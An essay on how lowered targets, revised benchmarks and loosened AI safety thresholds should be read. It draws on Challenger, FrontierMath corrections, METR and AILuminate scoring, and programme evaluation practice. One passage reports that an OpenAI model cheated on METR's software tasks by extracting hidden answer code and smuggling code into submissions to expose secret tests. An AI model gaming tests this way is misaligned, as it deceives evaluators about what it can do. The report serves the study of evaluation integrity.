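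The shuttle's run of safe flights was much weaker evidence of safety than it looked. Feynman reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss before the accident. If the engineers were right, the chance of 24 safe flights was 0.99^24, or about 79%, so a clean record was likely even if the managers were wrong by a factor of a thousand. By the end of the programme, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, about 1 in 68.

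If each release of an AI model carried a 1% risk of disaster, a company would probably get through 24 releases without one. So although a safe record is evidence that the risk isn't enormous, it can't justify relaxing a threshold meant to prevent rare disasters.

The night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous launch. NASA officials challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later testified that they had been expected to prove that the launch was unsafe. Anthropic came close to the same difficulty in February 2026, when it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its research threshold but admitted that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Unlike NASA's managers, it responded to the doubt by publishing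 an extra report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

Feynman did not find the same decline everywhere at NASA. He praised the shuttle's flight software group, where a separate team looked for faults as if it were a hostile customer and staff investigated the origin of any error found late. Outside reviewers such as METR could do a similar job for AI developers, if they can see the evidence and publish what they find.

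The comparison with *Challenger* fails in some important respects. NASA's standards eroded through internal reviews and waivers, and senior officials did not know about some of the decisions. Anthropic and OpenAI publish their policies, so critics can compare versions within days. NASA's engineers could also judge damage against a physical design. AI developers are guessing where danger begins, so a change that looks like drift may sometimes be an honest correction.

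The greatest difference is competition. NASA grounded the shuttle for 32 months after the accident, which removed the risk to crews during that time. If Anthropic stopped for 32 months, its rivals could go on releasing models, some perhaps with weaker safeguards. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) now proposes legislation with risk assessments, outside testing and speed limits for all frontier developers. Such a law would weaken the argument that stopping alone achieves little, at least among companies in the country that passed it. It would also prevent a developer from loosening the threshold by editing its own policy.

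## How should revised AI benchmarks and missed roll-out targets be read?

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing AI systems. Its organisers may correct errors in its answer key or make the tasks easier, and either change can raise every score without any system getting better. Many safety thresholds depend on a test score, so a change to the test can move a model across a threshold.

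To find out how much of a gain comes from the test, an evaluator can score an old and a new system on both versions. Suppose the results look like this (the figures are invented):

| | Original test | Corrected test |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 30% | 45% |
| New system | 50% | 65% |

The new system scores 20 points higher than the old one on either version of the test. Comparing the old system's score on the original version with the new system's score on the corrected version gives a gain of 35 points, but 15 of those come from correcting the test. Comparing both systems on the same version avoids this error because only the system changes, as with the fixed yardstick for school pass marks.

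Rescoring measures the effect of a change but doesn't explain it. Swapping hard questions for easy ones could produce the same table as correcting faulty ones. Somebody has to look at the changed questions to tell whether the revision corrected errors, such as a wrong answer key, or lowered the standard, for example by removing sound questions because systems fail them.

Correcting a test can also change what a pass mark means. If a company had promised a score of 60% by the end of the year, the new system would miss that target on the original test and meet it on the corrected one. The company could argue that it had promised to solve 60% of the problems and that a faulty test had undercounted its successes. That is a good argument if the original test marked correct answers wrong, but readers should still see both scores.

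### A mathematics test with errors in 42% of its problems

FrontierMath, run by the research organisation Epoch AI, is a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems, nearly all unpublished. Its hardest part, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems. In a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* dated 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all problems, and promised new scores once people had checked the findings.

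The human review found more errors. The corrected version of 12 June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed seven, which left 43. Scores normally exclude two public problems among the 43, so a Tier 4 score now covers 41 problems. The earlier number was 48, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

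In July 2025 the best model on FrontierMath Tier 4 was OpenAI's o4-mini, which scored 6.3% (Wolf, 2025, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*), or three problems out of 48. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version, or 40 out of 41. The percentages are not strictly comparable because the problem sets differ.

The scores still limit how much the correction could matter (these calculations are not Epoch's). If o4-mini had solved all 12 corrected problems in addition to its original three, it would have scored 15 out of 41, or 37%, far below Astra's score. If the original version had marked Astra wrong on all 12 corrected problems and all seven that Epoch removed, Astra would still have scored at least 28 out of 48, or 58%. So most of the progress is real even in these extreme cases, although "from 6% to 98%" compares scores from two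 versions of the test.

The correction matters much more for comparisons over a few months. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a digital agency's article based partly on a secondary leaderboard, puts GPT-5.5 at about 35% on the old Tier 4 and 72.5% on the new one. The agency attributes most of the increase to the correction. But even if the model had gained all 12 corrected problems and lost none, its score would have risen only from 17 out of 48 (35%) to 29 out of 41 (71%). Something else probably contributed, such as different settings or random variation between runs. The agency warns that the figures were taken at different times and have wide margins of error.

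News reports can mix scores from different versions without making this clear. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the new Tier 4 and that an earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.5, scored below 10% in early 2026. The corrected version did not exist then, so the lower score presumably comes from the old one. Anthropic's models had certainly improved, but the article's figures don't show by how much.

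Epoch has done part of the necessary rescoring. According to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a page that collects Epoch's announcements, Epoch added scores on the corrected version for some notable models, including recent Claude Opus models. All the scores rose and the rankings stayed broadly similar, as would be expected if the errors had mostly caused correct answers to be marked wrong. The results also suggest that the old version was a reasonable guide to which model was better, even though its percentages were too low.

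#### Smaller changes to the same test

FrontierMath scores had also changed before the 2026 correction. In November 2025 Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) for each problem, because they increasingly ran out. It retested only some recent, high-performing models. Raising the limit is fair if a model was failing because it ran out of tokens, but older models that were not retested kept scores from the lower limit.

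In January 2026 Epoch found faults in two Tier 4 problems. It could regrade the existing answers to one. The other had a faulty statement, so Epoch gave the corrected problem only to models that had scored over 10%. A model with four right answers out of 48 (8.3%) did not get another try, although one more right answer would have raised its score to 10.4%. The unfairness is small, because a single problem is worth only about two percentage points, but it favours models that were already ahead.

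Epoch also needed a rule for scoring technical failures. When it tested Grok 4 in July 2025, eight of the 48 problems had connection errors, and Epoch generally marked such problems as wrong. Grok 4 solved one problem, for a score of 2%. If it had also solved all eight of those problems, it would have scored 19%. A rule about missing answers can therefore change the score a lot on a short test, although a model that solved only one of the other 40 problems would have been very unlikely to solve all eight.

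Epoch is not entirely independent of the companies whose models it tests. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, and Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* states that OpenAI had exclusive access to 28 Tier 4 problems and their solutions, while Epoch held back another 20. This access could have given OpenAI's models an advantage. But in that test, GPT-5.2 Pro solved five of the 28 problems OpenAI could see and ten of the 20 it couldn't. This is some evidence that the access did not inflate that model's score, though the two groups of problems may differ in difficulty.

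The choice of version could settle a safety decision that depended on Tier 4. Suppose a developer promised to restrict access to any model that solved half the problems. On Digital Applied's figures, GPT-5.5 would fall below that limit on the old version and exceed it on the new one, so a developer that kept quoting the old score could release the model without restriction. The correction makes the safety rule stricter in effect, because the model turns out to be more capable than people thought. If a company had promised its investors a score of 50%, the same correction would turn a miss into a success.

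### Three scores for one model

A change in scoring can matter even when the tasks stay the same. METR measures an AI system by its 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the system has a 50% chance of completing. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this is not how long the system can run. A system with a ten-hour horizon might take only a few minutes to finish a task that would take a person ten hours.

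In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and found that it often cheated. Its rate of detected cheating was the highest of any public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a fault in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of the secret tests.

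METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

The differences are so large because METR estimates the horizon from a fitted curve. The curve shows how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and the horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. For a strong model, that point depends largely on the longest tasks, and there are few of them, so changing the results of a handful can move the estimate by days.

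A simpler example shows the principle. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two.

| Treatment of cheating | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 4 out of 10 | 40% |
| Discard | 4 out of 6 | 67% |
| Success | 8 out of 10 | 80% |

The model's success rate is below 50% under METR's standard rule and above 50% under either alternative, so its time horizon would be shorter than these tasks under the standard rule and longer under the alternatives.

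Each rule for scoring cheating has its own bias. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of the tasks honestly without the shortcut. Discarding the attempts avoids this, but the remaining tasks may be unrepresentative. For GPT-5.6 Sol, discarding them left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, which is why the interval runs from 13 hours to more than a year of continuous work. Counting cheating as success credits the model with software work it didn't do.

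The best way to score cheating depends on the decision. A company choosing a model to write its software should probably count cheating as failure, because it wants working code. Someone deciding whether a model is dangerous has more reason to worry about underestimating its abilities, and skill at getting round restrictions is itself a bad sign. The 11.3-hour figure alone is therefore a poor basis for judging danger.

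If a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model with a horizon of at least 40 hours, about a working week, GPT-5.6 Sol would need them under both alternative rules but not under the standard one. A developer that could choose the rule after seeing the results could therefore decide whether the safeguards applied. METR avoided this problem by keeping its usual rule and publishing the alternatives. The 11.3-hour figure is therefore the one to compare with those of earlier models, but the comparison is weaker than usual because this model cheated more than they did.

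METR did not consider any of the three figures robust and did not base its safety judgement on them. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, because other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI supplied those scores and, under a confidentiality agreement, had to review and approve METR's post. METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the arrangement as robust formal oversight. The evidence for the safety judgement is thus more stable than the time horizon, though outsiders can check less of it.

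### A safety grade that depends on other systems

FrontierMath and METR's tasks measure what a system can do, while AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how often a chatbot gives a harmful answer. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, the official test uses 12,000 secret prompts in each language, covering 12 kinds of hazard, such as violent crime and self-harm. A set of other AI models classifies each answer by whether it breaks the rules.

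The technical paper *AILuminate* (2025) defines a system's score as the percentage of its answers that break the rules. MLCommons divides this score by that of a reference system, and the resulting ratio determines most of the grades.

| Grade | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Harmful answers at or below 0.1% |
| Very Good | At most half the reference's rate |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference's rate |
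| Fair | From 1.5 to under 3 times the reference's rate |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference's rate |

MLCommons sets the reference at the worse of the scores from the two "accessible" systems that do best on the benchmark. Accessible systems have fewer than 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and relatively open weights. If the two systems give harmful answers 1% and 2% of the time, the reference is 2%.

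A system's grade can therefore change without any change in the system. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers 2.4% of the time.

| Reference's rate | Ratio | The chatbot's grade |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.48 | Very Good |
| 2% | 1.2 | Good |
| 1% | 2.4 | Fair |
| 0.5% | 4.8 | Poor |

One new model from an unrelated company could lower a chatbot's grade. If a small open system with a rate of 1.2% joined the two in the earlier example, the reference would fall from 2% to 1.2% the next time MLCommons calculated it. The chatbot's ratio would then rise to 2, and its grade would drop from Good to Fair.

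According to the paper, the reference is likely to improve over time, which would make the grades harder to earn. This is a sensible way to keep a standard current, and it means MLCommons doesn't have to decide each year what counts as good. But it works only if small open models keep getting safer. If they became less safe, the standard would fall even if the grading table stayed the same.

The relative scale also guarantees that at least two accessible systems earn Good or better, however unsafe they are. If the best two gave harmful answers 20% and 25% of the time, both would be Good. The page for the French version, MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, lists two small open models, Gemma 2 9b and Phi 3.5 Mini Instruct, as Good. MLCommons describes Good in one answer of its guide as a "competitive" level of safety and in another as the "minimum acceptable" level given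 the state of the art. These are different claims, because a system can be competitive in a field where no system is acceptably safe.

Only the Excellent grade has a fixed standard, and it is very strict at 0.1% harmful answers, or 12 on a test of 12,000 prompts. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, which also tests how well systems resist users' attempts to trick them, reports that no system earned Excellent for safety and three earned Very Good. No system had earned Excellent on AILuminate 1.0 either.

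Errors by the AI judges affect the fixed and relative grades differently. MLCommons designed the judges to miss as few harmful answers as possible, so they wrongly flag many safe ones. Thirteen such mistakes would be enough to keep a perfectly safe system from being graded Excellent. The paper argues that the relative grades suffer less because the reference is judged with the same bias. This is partly true, but if the mistakes add a similar amount to every score, they also make systems look more alike. Suppose a chatbot's true rate of harmful answers is 2% and the reference's is 1%, which gives a ratio of 2 and a grade of Fair. If the judges wrongly flag another 1.5% of answers from each, the rates become 3.5% and 2.5%, the ratio falls to 1.4, and the chatbot's grade rises to Good.

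If a hospital buys only chatbots graded Good or better, the same product might qualify one year and fail the next because other companies had released safer models. The hospital might welcome that, since it could now buy something safer. It would be more worrying if the product qualified only because the reference had become worse. The hospital would need the two percentages behind the grade to tell whether the product or the reference had changed.

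MLCommons kept the same multiples when it moved from version 1.0 to version 1.1, so it did not revise its pass marks in the usual sense. It has stricter rules than most about old results. Under the policy in the paper, companies that publish results from a withdrawn version must declare them obsolete and unfit for safety decisions. Its messaging rules require anyone who quotes a top-level grade to name the language, version and system, and MLCommons also asks for the date they looked it up. This lets a buyer at least tell when two grades came from different tests.

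The published grades omit some eligible systems. The French page lists three, from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA, whose makers prohibited testing or asked MLCommons to leave out the results. MLCommons also warns that a good result means only that the test found no critical weakness. The benchmark doesn't check whether answers are useful, so a chatbot that refused every request could in principle get the top grade.

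### Roll-out targets

A roll-out target, such as a number of users or a sales figure, leaves less room for argument over scoring than a benchmark does. But the same company usually sets the target, counts the result and decides when to announce it.

ChatGPT reached OpenAI's target of a billion weekly users months later than planned, though the level of the target did not change. OpenAI then announced a figure of 1.2 billion. Exceeding the target by 20% is a real achievement, but it can't show that the company was on time, because almost any growing service will pass its target eventually.

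Suppose a service has 900 million users on the day it was meant to have a billion, and grows by 4% a month. (The starting figure and growth rate are invented.) It will reach a billion in just under three months and 1.2 billion in a little over seven. An announcement at that point could truthfully say that the service had exceeded its target by 20%, without mentioning that it was 10% short on the target date. For a company that had bought computing power or borrowed money in the expectation of meeting the original date, the delay might matter more than the final number.

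OpenAI also measured the result itself. Outsiders can estimate visits to a website, but only the company can count its users, and it has to decide how to treat someone who has two accounts or opens the app once by accident. The weekly user count is consistent if the company keeps the same rules, but it is a poor guide to how much people rely on the service, because someone who asks one question a week counts as much as someone who uses it all day.

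#### A goal with a late definition

OpenAI said it had met another goal on time, but the goal was vague. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an internal goal of having an automated AI research intern, running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs (the chips used for AI), by September 2026. He said the company might miss it. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the goal.

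| | October 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Description | An automated AI research intern | A system that does well-defined research tasks |
| Length of task | Not given | A few days of a skilled researcher's time |
| Supervision | Not given | Works under human direction |
| Scale | Hundreds of thousands of GPUs | Not part of the definition |

The later definition is much better because it specifies a kind of task and its length. It also fairly describes an intern, who normally works on other people's questions. But Altman's first wording did not specify what the intern had to be able to do, and its only number, the number of GPUs, is missing from the later definition. A reader in 2025 might have expected an "automated" intern to need little help. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. That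 result would look like a shortfall if the definition required the system to work alone.

OpenAI may have had the same definition in mind from the start, so this does not show that it lowered its standard. But meeting the goal is weak evidence of anything beyond what the September definition describes. OpenAI could strengthen the claim by publishing the success rate on tasks of a few days, with and without human help, and letting an outside group choose some of the tasks. It could also do this now for its next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, before anybody knows the result.

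#### Did Microsoft cut its sales quotas?

In December 2025 the technology news site The Information reported that Microsoft had lowered sales targets for AI agents after many of its salespeople missed them. In one American sales unit, fewer than a fifth of salespeople had met a target of increasing by 50% what customers spent on Foundry, a Microsoft service for building AI agents. According to the report, Microsoft set the growth target for the new financial year at about 25%.

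Microsoft denied that it had lowered its total sales quotas for AI products, and said the report had confused growth with quotas. A growth target is a percentage increase, while a quota is the amount a salesperson has to sell. The distinction can matter, even though it sounds like an evasion.

Suppose a unit sold $100 million of a product one year and had to sell 50% more, or $150 million, the next. The new quota then depends on what the unit actually sold.

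| Actual sales | New growth target | New quota | Compared with the old $150 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $110 million | 25% | $137.5 million | Lower |
| $120 million | 25% | $150 million | The same |
| $130 million | 25% | $162.5 million | Higher |

In all three cases, the unit missed its target and Microsoft halved the growth rate, but the quota fell in only one. (The amounts are invented.) The total quota could also stay the same while individual quotas changed, because Microsoft could cut one team's quota and raise another's by the same amount.

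So the report and the denial could both be true. If The Information's figures are right, the growth target fell for at least some teams. The lower target applied to a new year, so it would not erase the earlier miss, but a salesperson who had missed the old target would have beaten the new one with 30% growth. Microsoft sets the quotas and counts the sales, and has published neither for these teams, so outsiders can't tell which of the three cases applies. The sales figures themselves would be better evidence of demand for AI agents.

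## What should an evaluator report when a target has been lowered?

An evaluator who knows the original and lowered targets and has a reliable count of results still has to decide which comparison to open the report with. Suppose a programme has $12 million to train 10,000 people as electricians. Partway through, the funder cuts the target to 6,000. The programme spends all its money and trains 6,600 people, of whom 5,900 would have found training elsewhere. The evaluator could describe this result in at least five ways.

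| Approach | Result |
|---|---|
| Use only the original target | 66%, or 3,400 people short |
| Use only the revised target | 110%, or 600 people over |
| Average the two, weighted by spending | 79% if the programme had spent 70% of its money before the cut, 97% if it had spent 30% |
| Report both and merge nothing | 66% of the original target and 110% of the revised one |
| Ignore the targets and estimate the effect | 700 more people trained than without the programme |

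Cutting the target also raises the cost per person against which the programme is judged. The original plan allowed $1,200 per person, and the programme spent $1,818 per person, which is 52% more. But $12 million divided by the revised target is $2,000, so the managers could claim to have trained people for 9% less than planned.

### The original target or the revised one?

The case for using only the original target is that the funder relied on it when choosing the programme, as funders do with early cost estimates. Suppose the funder turned down a rival that had offered to train 8,000 people for the same $12 million. The winner trained 6,600, so the funder might have done better with the rival. If evaluators measure the winner only against its revised target, it scores 110%, and future applicants learn that they can gain by promising too much.

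The Independent Evaluation Group comes close to this view when it tells reviewers to check an efficacy grade by asking how far the project achieved "the objectives promised". But reviewers can also rate the relevance of a project's objectives as only modest if the project did not update them when circumstances changed. For example, a programme that trained 10,000 electricians after the building industry had collapsed would meet its original target but leave many of them without work.

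The OECD, whose criteria aid agencies use widely, provides support for the revised target. Its *Evaluation Criteria* (2019) defines effectiveness as how far a programme has achieved, or is expected to achieve, its objectives and results, including any differences in results between groups. The definition does not specify whether the original or revised objectives count. The OECD's longer guide, *Understanding the six criteria*, states that for adaptive programmes, which change repeatedly as their managers learn, an evaluation of effectiveness "should reflect current objectives".

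Using the revised target as well as the original makes sense for a programme that sets out to experiment. Suppose the managers start with four kinds of course, find that graduates of two of them rarely get jobs, and close those two. Fewer people finish a course, but more of them may end up in work. An evaluator who used only the original target would penalise the managers for closing courses that rarely led to jobs.

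The OECD asks evaluators to examine why managers changed a target, whether the objectives are demanding enough and whose needs the change put first. Looking at groups separately can reveal shortfalls that the total hides. If the programme had promised 5,000 places in the city and 5,000 in nearby villages, and had trained 5,600 people in the city and 1,000 in the villages, it would have reached 110% of its lowered target overall but fallen 80% short of its original plan for the villages.

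The revised target is therefore a fair test of a new plan, but only if the managers had good grounds for it.

### One figure or two?

The World Bank's split rating averages grades rather than percentages, but averaging the percentages in the training example raises the same problem. The programme trained 6,600 people in either case, but it scores 79% or 97% depending on how much it had spent before the target was cut. These are the scores it would get against targets of about 8,300 and 6,800, neither of which anyone promised.

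A single figure is still useful to a funder with hundreds of programmes. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The World Bank Group Outcome Orientation at the Country Level* lists the advantages of rating country programmes: ratings impose some discipline on an assessment, are simple to communicate, can be added up and give people something definite to dispute. It also warns that ratings can distract from the substance, encourage gaming and get in the way of learning. An average may be worth calculating for a funder's statistics, where it gives managers some reason not to cut a target late, but it is a confusing way to describe one programme.

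An evaluator who reports 66% and 110% side by side doesn't have to invent a target, and readers can see that the funder changed the target and by how much. Under American law, the government similarly measures cost increases in weapons programmes from two baselines.

However, if an evaluator reports both figures without a judgement, the managers will quote the 110% and their critics the 66%. An evaluator who has read the correspondence, seen the forecasts and interviewed the managers should also say whether the cut was reasonable. This is the hardest part of her job, but she has more evidence for it than most readers do.

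### Ignoring the target

In 1972 the philosopher Michael Scriven proposed that evaluators work without knowing a programme's goals. Youker (2024), in *Scriven's Goal-Free Evaluation*, traces the idea to consumer magazines. Someone who tests washing machines for a magazine decides what a good machine should do and tests each one against that standard, without asking what the manufacturer was trying to achieve.

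Western Michigan University's presentation *Goal-Free Evaluation In Theory & Practice* (2017) quotes Scriven's argument that if a programme is achieving its goals, an evaluator should notice this without being told to look for it. It also quotes the evaluator James Popham, who compared programmes to a baseball pitcher hoping to keep the other team from scoring. The final score counts, whatever the pitcher intended. An evaluator who never sees the target can't be misled if it has been lowered.

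In Youker's four steps, the evaluator chooses relevant effects to examine without referring to the goals, finds out what happened, works out whether the programme could plausibly have caused it, and judges whether the effects were good, bad or neutral. The third step requires a comparison with what would have happened without the programme, and this changes the assessment of the training programme.

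| | People trained | Extra people trained because of the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Original target | 10,000 | 4,100 |
| Revised target | 6,000 | 100 |
| Result | 6,600 | 700 |

The funder cut the target by 40%, but if the same 5,900 people would have found training elsewhere under either target, it cut the programme's expected contribution by about 98%. The programme also spent about $17,100 for each extra person trained, not $1,818. Some of that money spared other funders or employers from paying to train the other 5,900, but that probably wasn't the funder's aim.

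The weakness of this approach is the estimate of 5,900. If it could be off by 500 in either direction, or about 8%, the programme may have added anywhere from 200 to 1,200 people. The Independent Evaluation Group notes that World Bank programmes are rarely tested with randomised experiments, and that an "airtight" comparison is often difficult or impossible. Its reviewers look instead at timelines, trends before and after the project, and trends in areas the project did not reach. This evidence could show that the programme probably helped, but it might not show whether it added 200 people or 1,200.

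An evaluator also needs a standard for deciding whether 700 is a good result. Scriven compared a programme's effects with people's needs, but Youker leaves that step out. A funder could compare benefits with costs, although this wouldn't show whether the programme achieved what it promised. If each extra trainee earns $20,000 more over a working life, the total benefit is $14 million and the programme was worth its $12 million cost. If the gain is $15,000, the total benefit is $10.5 million, which is less than the programme cost.

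In Youker's experience, most evaluators don't consider goal-free evaluation feasible. He replies that they sometimes have no choice. In 2005, for example, anonymous donors in Kalamazoo, Michigan, offered to make college free for graduates of the city's public schools and refused to state their goals publicly. Other evaluators know the goals but give them no special importance.

In a case study by Youker, Zielinski and colleagues, people who used both goal-free and goal-based evaluations valued the goal-free ones partly as a supplement to the others. This seems a good use for goal-free evaluation when a funder has lowered a target. One evaluator could reconstruct the target's history while another, who has seen neither the original target nor the lowered one, estimates the programme's effect.

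#### Accountability for learning

The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group has proposed another alternative to targets for the Bank's country programmes, which combine loans, advice and investment in one country. It argues that country teams should be accountable for giving well-evidenced accounts of their successes and failures, and for learning and adapting, "not for reaching predefined indicators".

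The argument is convincing at that level. A country's employment rate depends on its government, its trading partners and many other donors, so a target for it would mostly measure their work. A fixed list of indicators also leaves out much of what the Bank does, such as advising ministries and building institutions.

The argument applies much less to a training programme. The group accepts that targets work well when an indicator is a reasonable measure of success, staff already collect the data, and the link between the work and the result is well understood. Counting trainees is fairly simple, although a count does not show whether they found jobs. A team can also describe almost any failure as a lesson. The group wants senior managers or the Bank's board to judge the evidence, but it reports that the board pays less attention to projects when they close than when it approves them.

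### A procedure for evaluators

Under the procedure proposed here, the evaluator starts from the original target, reports the revised one alongside it, and assesses the programme's effect separately from the quality of its management.

#### Recovering the record

The evaluator should first list every version of the target, with its date, deadline and counting rule, including any indicator that the programme dropped. For each change she should record what the managers knew at the time, who approved the change and the reason they gave. The record for the training programme might look like this:

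| | January 2023 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 10,000 people by December 2025 | 6,000 people by December 2025 |
| People trained so far | None | 2,000 |
| Money spent so far | None | $3.6 million |
| Managers' forecast | 10,000 | About 6,700 |
| Who approved it | The funder's board | The funder's regional director |
| Reason given | Not applicable | Courses had become more expensive |

This table shows that the new target was about 10% below the managers' own forecast, and that the person who approved the cut was more junior than the person who approved the original promise. Neither fact proves that the cut was wrong, but both are good reasons to examine it carefully.

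Managers do not always keep such records. The OECD advises evaluators to reconstruct the changes from annual and quarterly reports, monitoring data, minutes of meetings and announcements to staff, and to interview the people who made the decisions. Documents from before the change deserve more weight than later recollections, because a manager who knows how the programme ended may sincerely remember a better reason for the change than the one she had at the time.

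#### Testing the reason

A true reason can explain only part of a cut. In this case the evaluator can find out what similar courses cost at the time and calculate how many places $12 million would have bought. The table assumes that prices rose before the training began.

| Price of similar courses | Places for $12 million | Share of the cut explained | The 6,600 trained, as a share of those places |
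|---|---|---|---|
| $1,200 (unchanged) | 10,000 | None | 66% |
| $1,500 | 8,000 | Half | 83% |
| $2,000 | 6,000 | All | 110% |

If the price rose to $2,000, the cut was justified and the managers did well to pay only $1,818. If it rose to $1,500, a target of 8,000 would have been reasonable, and the programme fell 17% short of that. Nobody promised 8,000, so the evaluator should label it as her own calculation. She should also choose the similar courses herself, because the managers have a reason to pick expensive ones.

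The evaluator should ask whether the funder would have raised the target if prices had fallen. A funder that lowers targets after bad luck but never raises them after good luck will make its programmes look better than they are, even if each reduction is justified.

#### Reporting the result against every version

The next step is to compare the result with each version of the target. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Reference Annex Illustrative Examples for Independent Evaluation Group Validators* (2024) contains the figures needed to do this for the Nairobi project.

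| People who benefited | Original target | April 2017 | February 2019 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly, from the project as a whole | 1.5 million | 2.2 million | 3.2 million | 3.5 million |
| From improved sanitation | 100,000 | 10,000 | 14,000 | 49,000 |
| From all-season roads nearby | 100,000 | 100,000 | 350,000 | 414,800 |
| From a commuter rail station nearby | 500,000 | 350,000 | 280,000 | 350,000 |
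| From regular waste collection | Not given | Dropped | Dropped | Not given |

The rail figures show why each version of the target matters. The result was 30% short of the original target, equal to the first revised target and 25% above the second. A report that gave only the last comparison would be accurate but misleading.

The dropped indicator, waste collection, should stay in the table too. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group counted two of the four remaining indicators as achieved against their original targets. If the evaluator also counts waste collection, which has no result, the project achieved two out of five.

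#### Judging the managers separately

A missed target does not always reflect badly on the people who missed it. The Independent Evaluation Group gives the example of a flood that destroys everything a project achieved before reviewers assess it. The reviewers would not rate the project's efficacy favourably, but they could still rate the Bank's performance as satisfactory if it had done everything possible to prevent the loss.

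For the training programme, the evaluator should ask when the managers first noticed that courses were costing $1,800, how quickly they told the funder and what they tried before asking for a lower target. They might have noticed after the first few hundred trainees, long before June 2024. If they looked for cheaper colleges and warned the funder early, they deserve credit even though the programme trained 3,400 fewer people than it promised. If they waited a year, they are at fault for the delay even if the lower target was justified.

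Accountability for learning also belongs here. Evidence that managers learned and adapted can support a more favourable judgement of their work, but it doesn't increase the count of 6,600 people.

#### Choosing the words

The first sentence of a report often matters most, because many people read nothing else. It should give the number of people and the original target. If the evaluator uses a word such as "exceeded", she should say in the same sentence that the funder lowered the target.

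If the price of similar courses rose to $2,000, she could write:

> The programme trained 6,600 people, 66% of its original target of 10,000. It exceeded a lower target of 6,000, which the funder set in June 2024 because higher course prices had made the original unachievable.

If the price had not changed:

> The programme trained 6,600 people and missed its original target of 10,000 by 34%. The funder lowered the target to 6,000 in June 2024, when the managers already expected to train about 6,700. The evaluators found no rise in prices that would justify the lower target.

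If nobody could explain the change:

> The programme trained 6,600 people, 66% of the 10,000 in its approved plan. Later reports give the target as 6,000, but the evaluators found no record of who changed it or why, so they used the original.

In the last version, the evaluator doesn't accuse anyone of hiding a shortfall, since the managers may have had a good reason for lowering the target and lost the paperwork. But the evaluator also doesn't judge the programme by the lower target, because then managers with a weak reason would be better off keeping no record.

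An evaluator with a credible estimate of the programme's effect should add it in a separate sentence, with a range: "The evaluators estimate that between 200 and 1,200 of these people would not otherwise have found training."

### What changes for a safety threshold?

If an AI developer wrongly loosens a safety threshold and releases a dangerous model, an evaluator's report may come too late to help. Under one proposal, the original threshold would stay in force until someone independent of the developer had accepted the reason for changing it.

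Other fields have precedents. After the space shuttle *Columbia* broke apart in 2003, killing its crew of seven, the investigators recommended that NASA create an independent engineering authority. This authority would maintain the shuttle's technical standards and be the only body able to grant waivers from them, according to the recommendations reprinted by Spaceflight Now. Stephen Turcotte, one of the investigators, said in an article by Warwick that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins."

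American water law has a rule against "backsliding", which generally stops regulators from weakening certain limits on what a factory or sewage works discharges when it renews its permit. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *NPDES Permit Writers' Manual* (2010) lists exceptions, including substantial changes to the site, technical mistakes in the original permit, and new information (other than a revised test method) that would have justified a weaker limit at the start.

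A reviewer of AI thresholds could use similar grounds. In the earlier hacking example, suppose the new model solves 60% of the tasks, above the 50% threshold, and the developer asks to raise the threshold to 70%.

| Reason the developer gives | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| Beginners using ordinary software also solve 60% | Probably accept, if the reviewer can repeat the result |
| Some of the tasks have faulty answers | Correct the test and rescore the model, but keep the threshold |
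| A rival has released an equally capable model | Refuse for now, and examine separately how much danger another release would add |
| The safeguards won't be ready by the launch date | Refuse |

While the request is pending, an accurate public statement would be: "The model has crossed the developer's published threshold. The developer has asked to raise it, but no independent reviewer has accepted the change, so the extra safeguards still apply." Averaging the old and new thresholds would be meaningless, because the developer has to know whether to apply the safeguards.

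#### Would this freeze bad thresholds?

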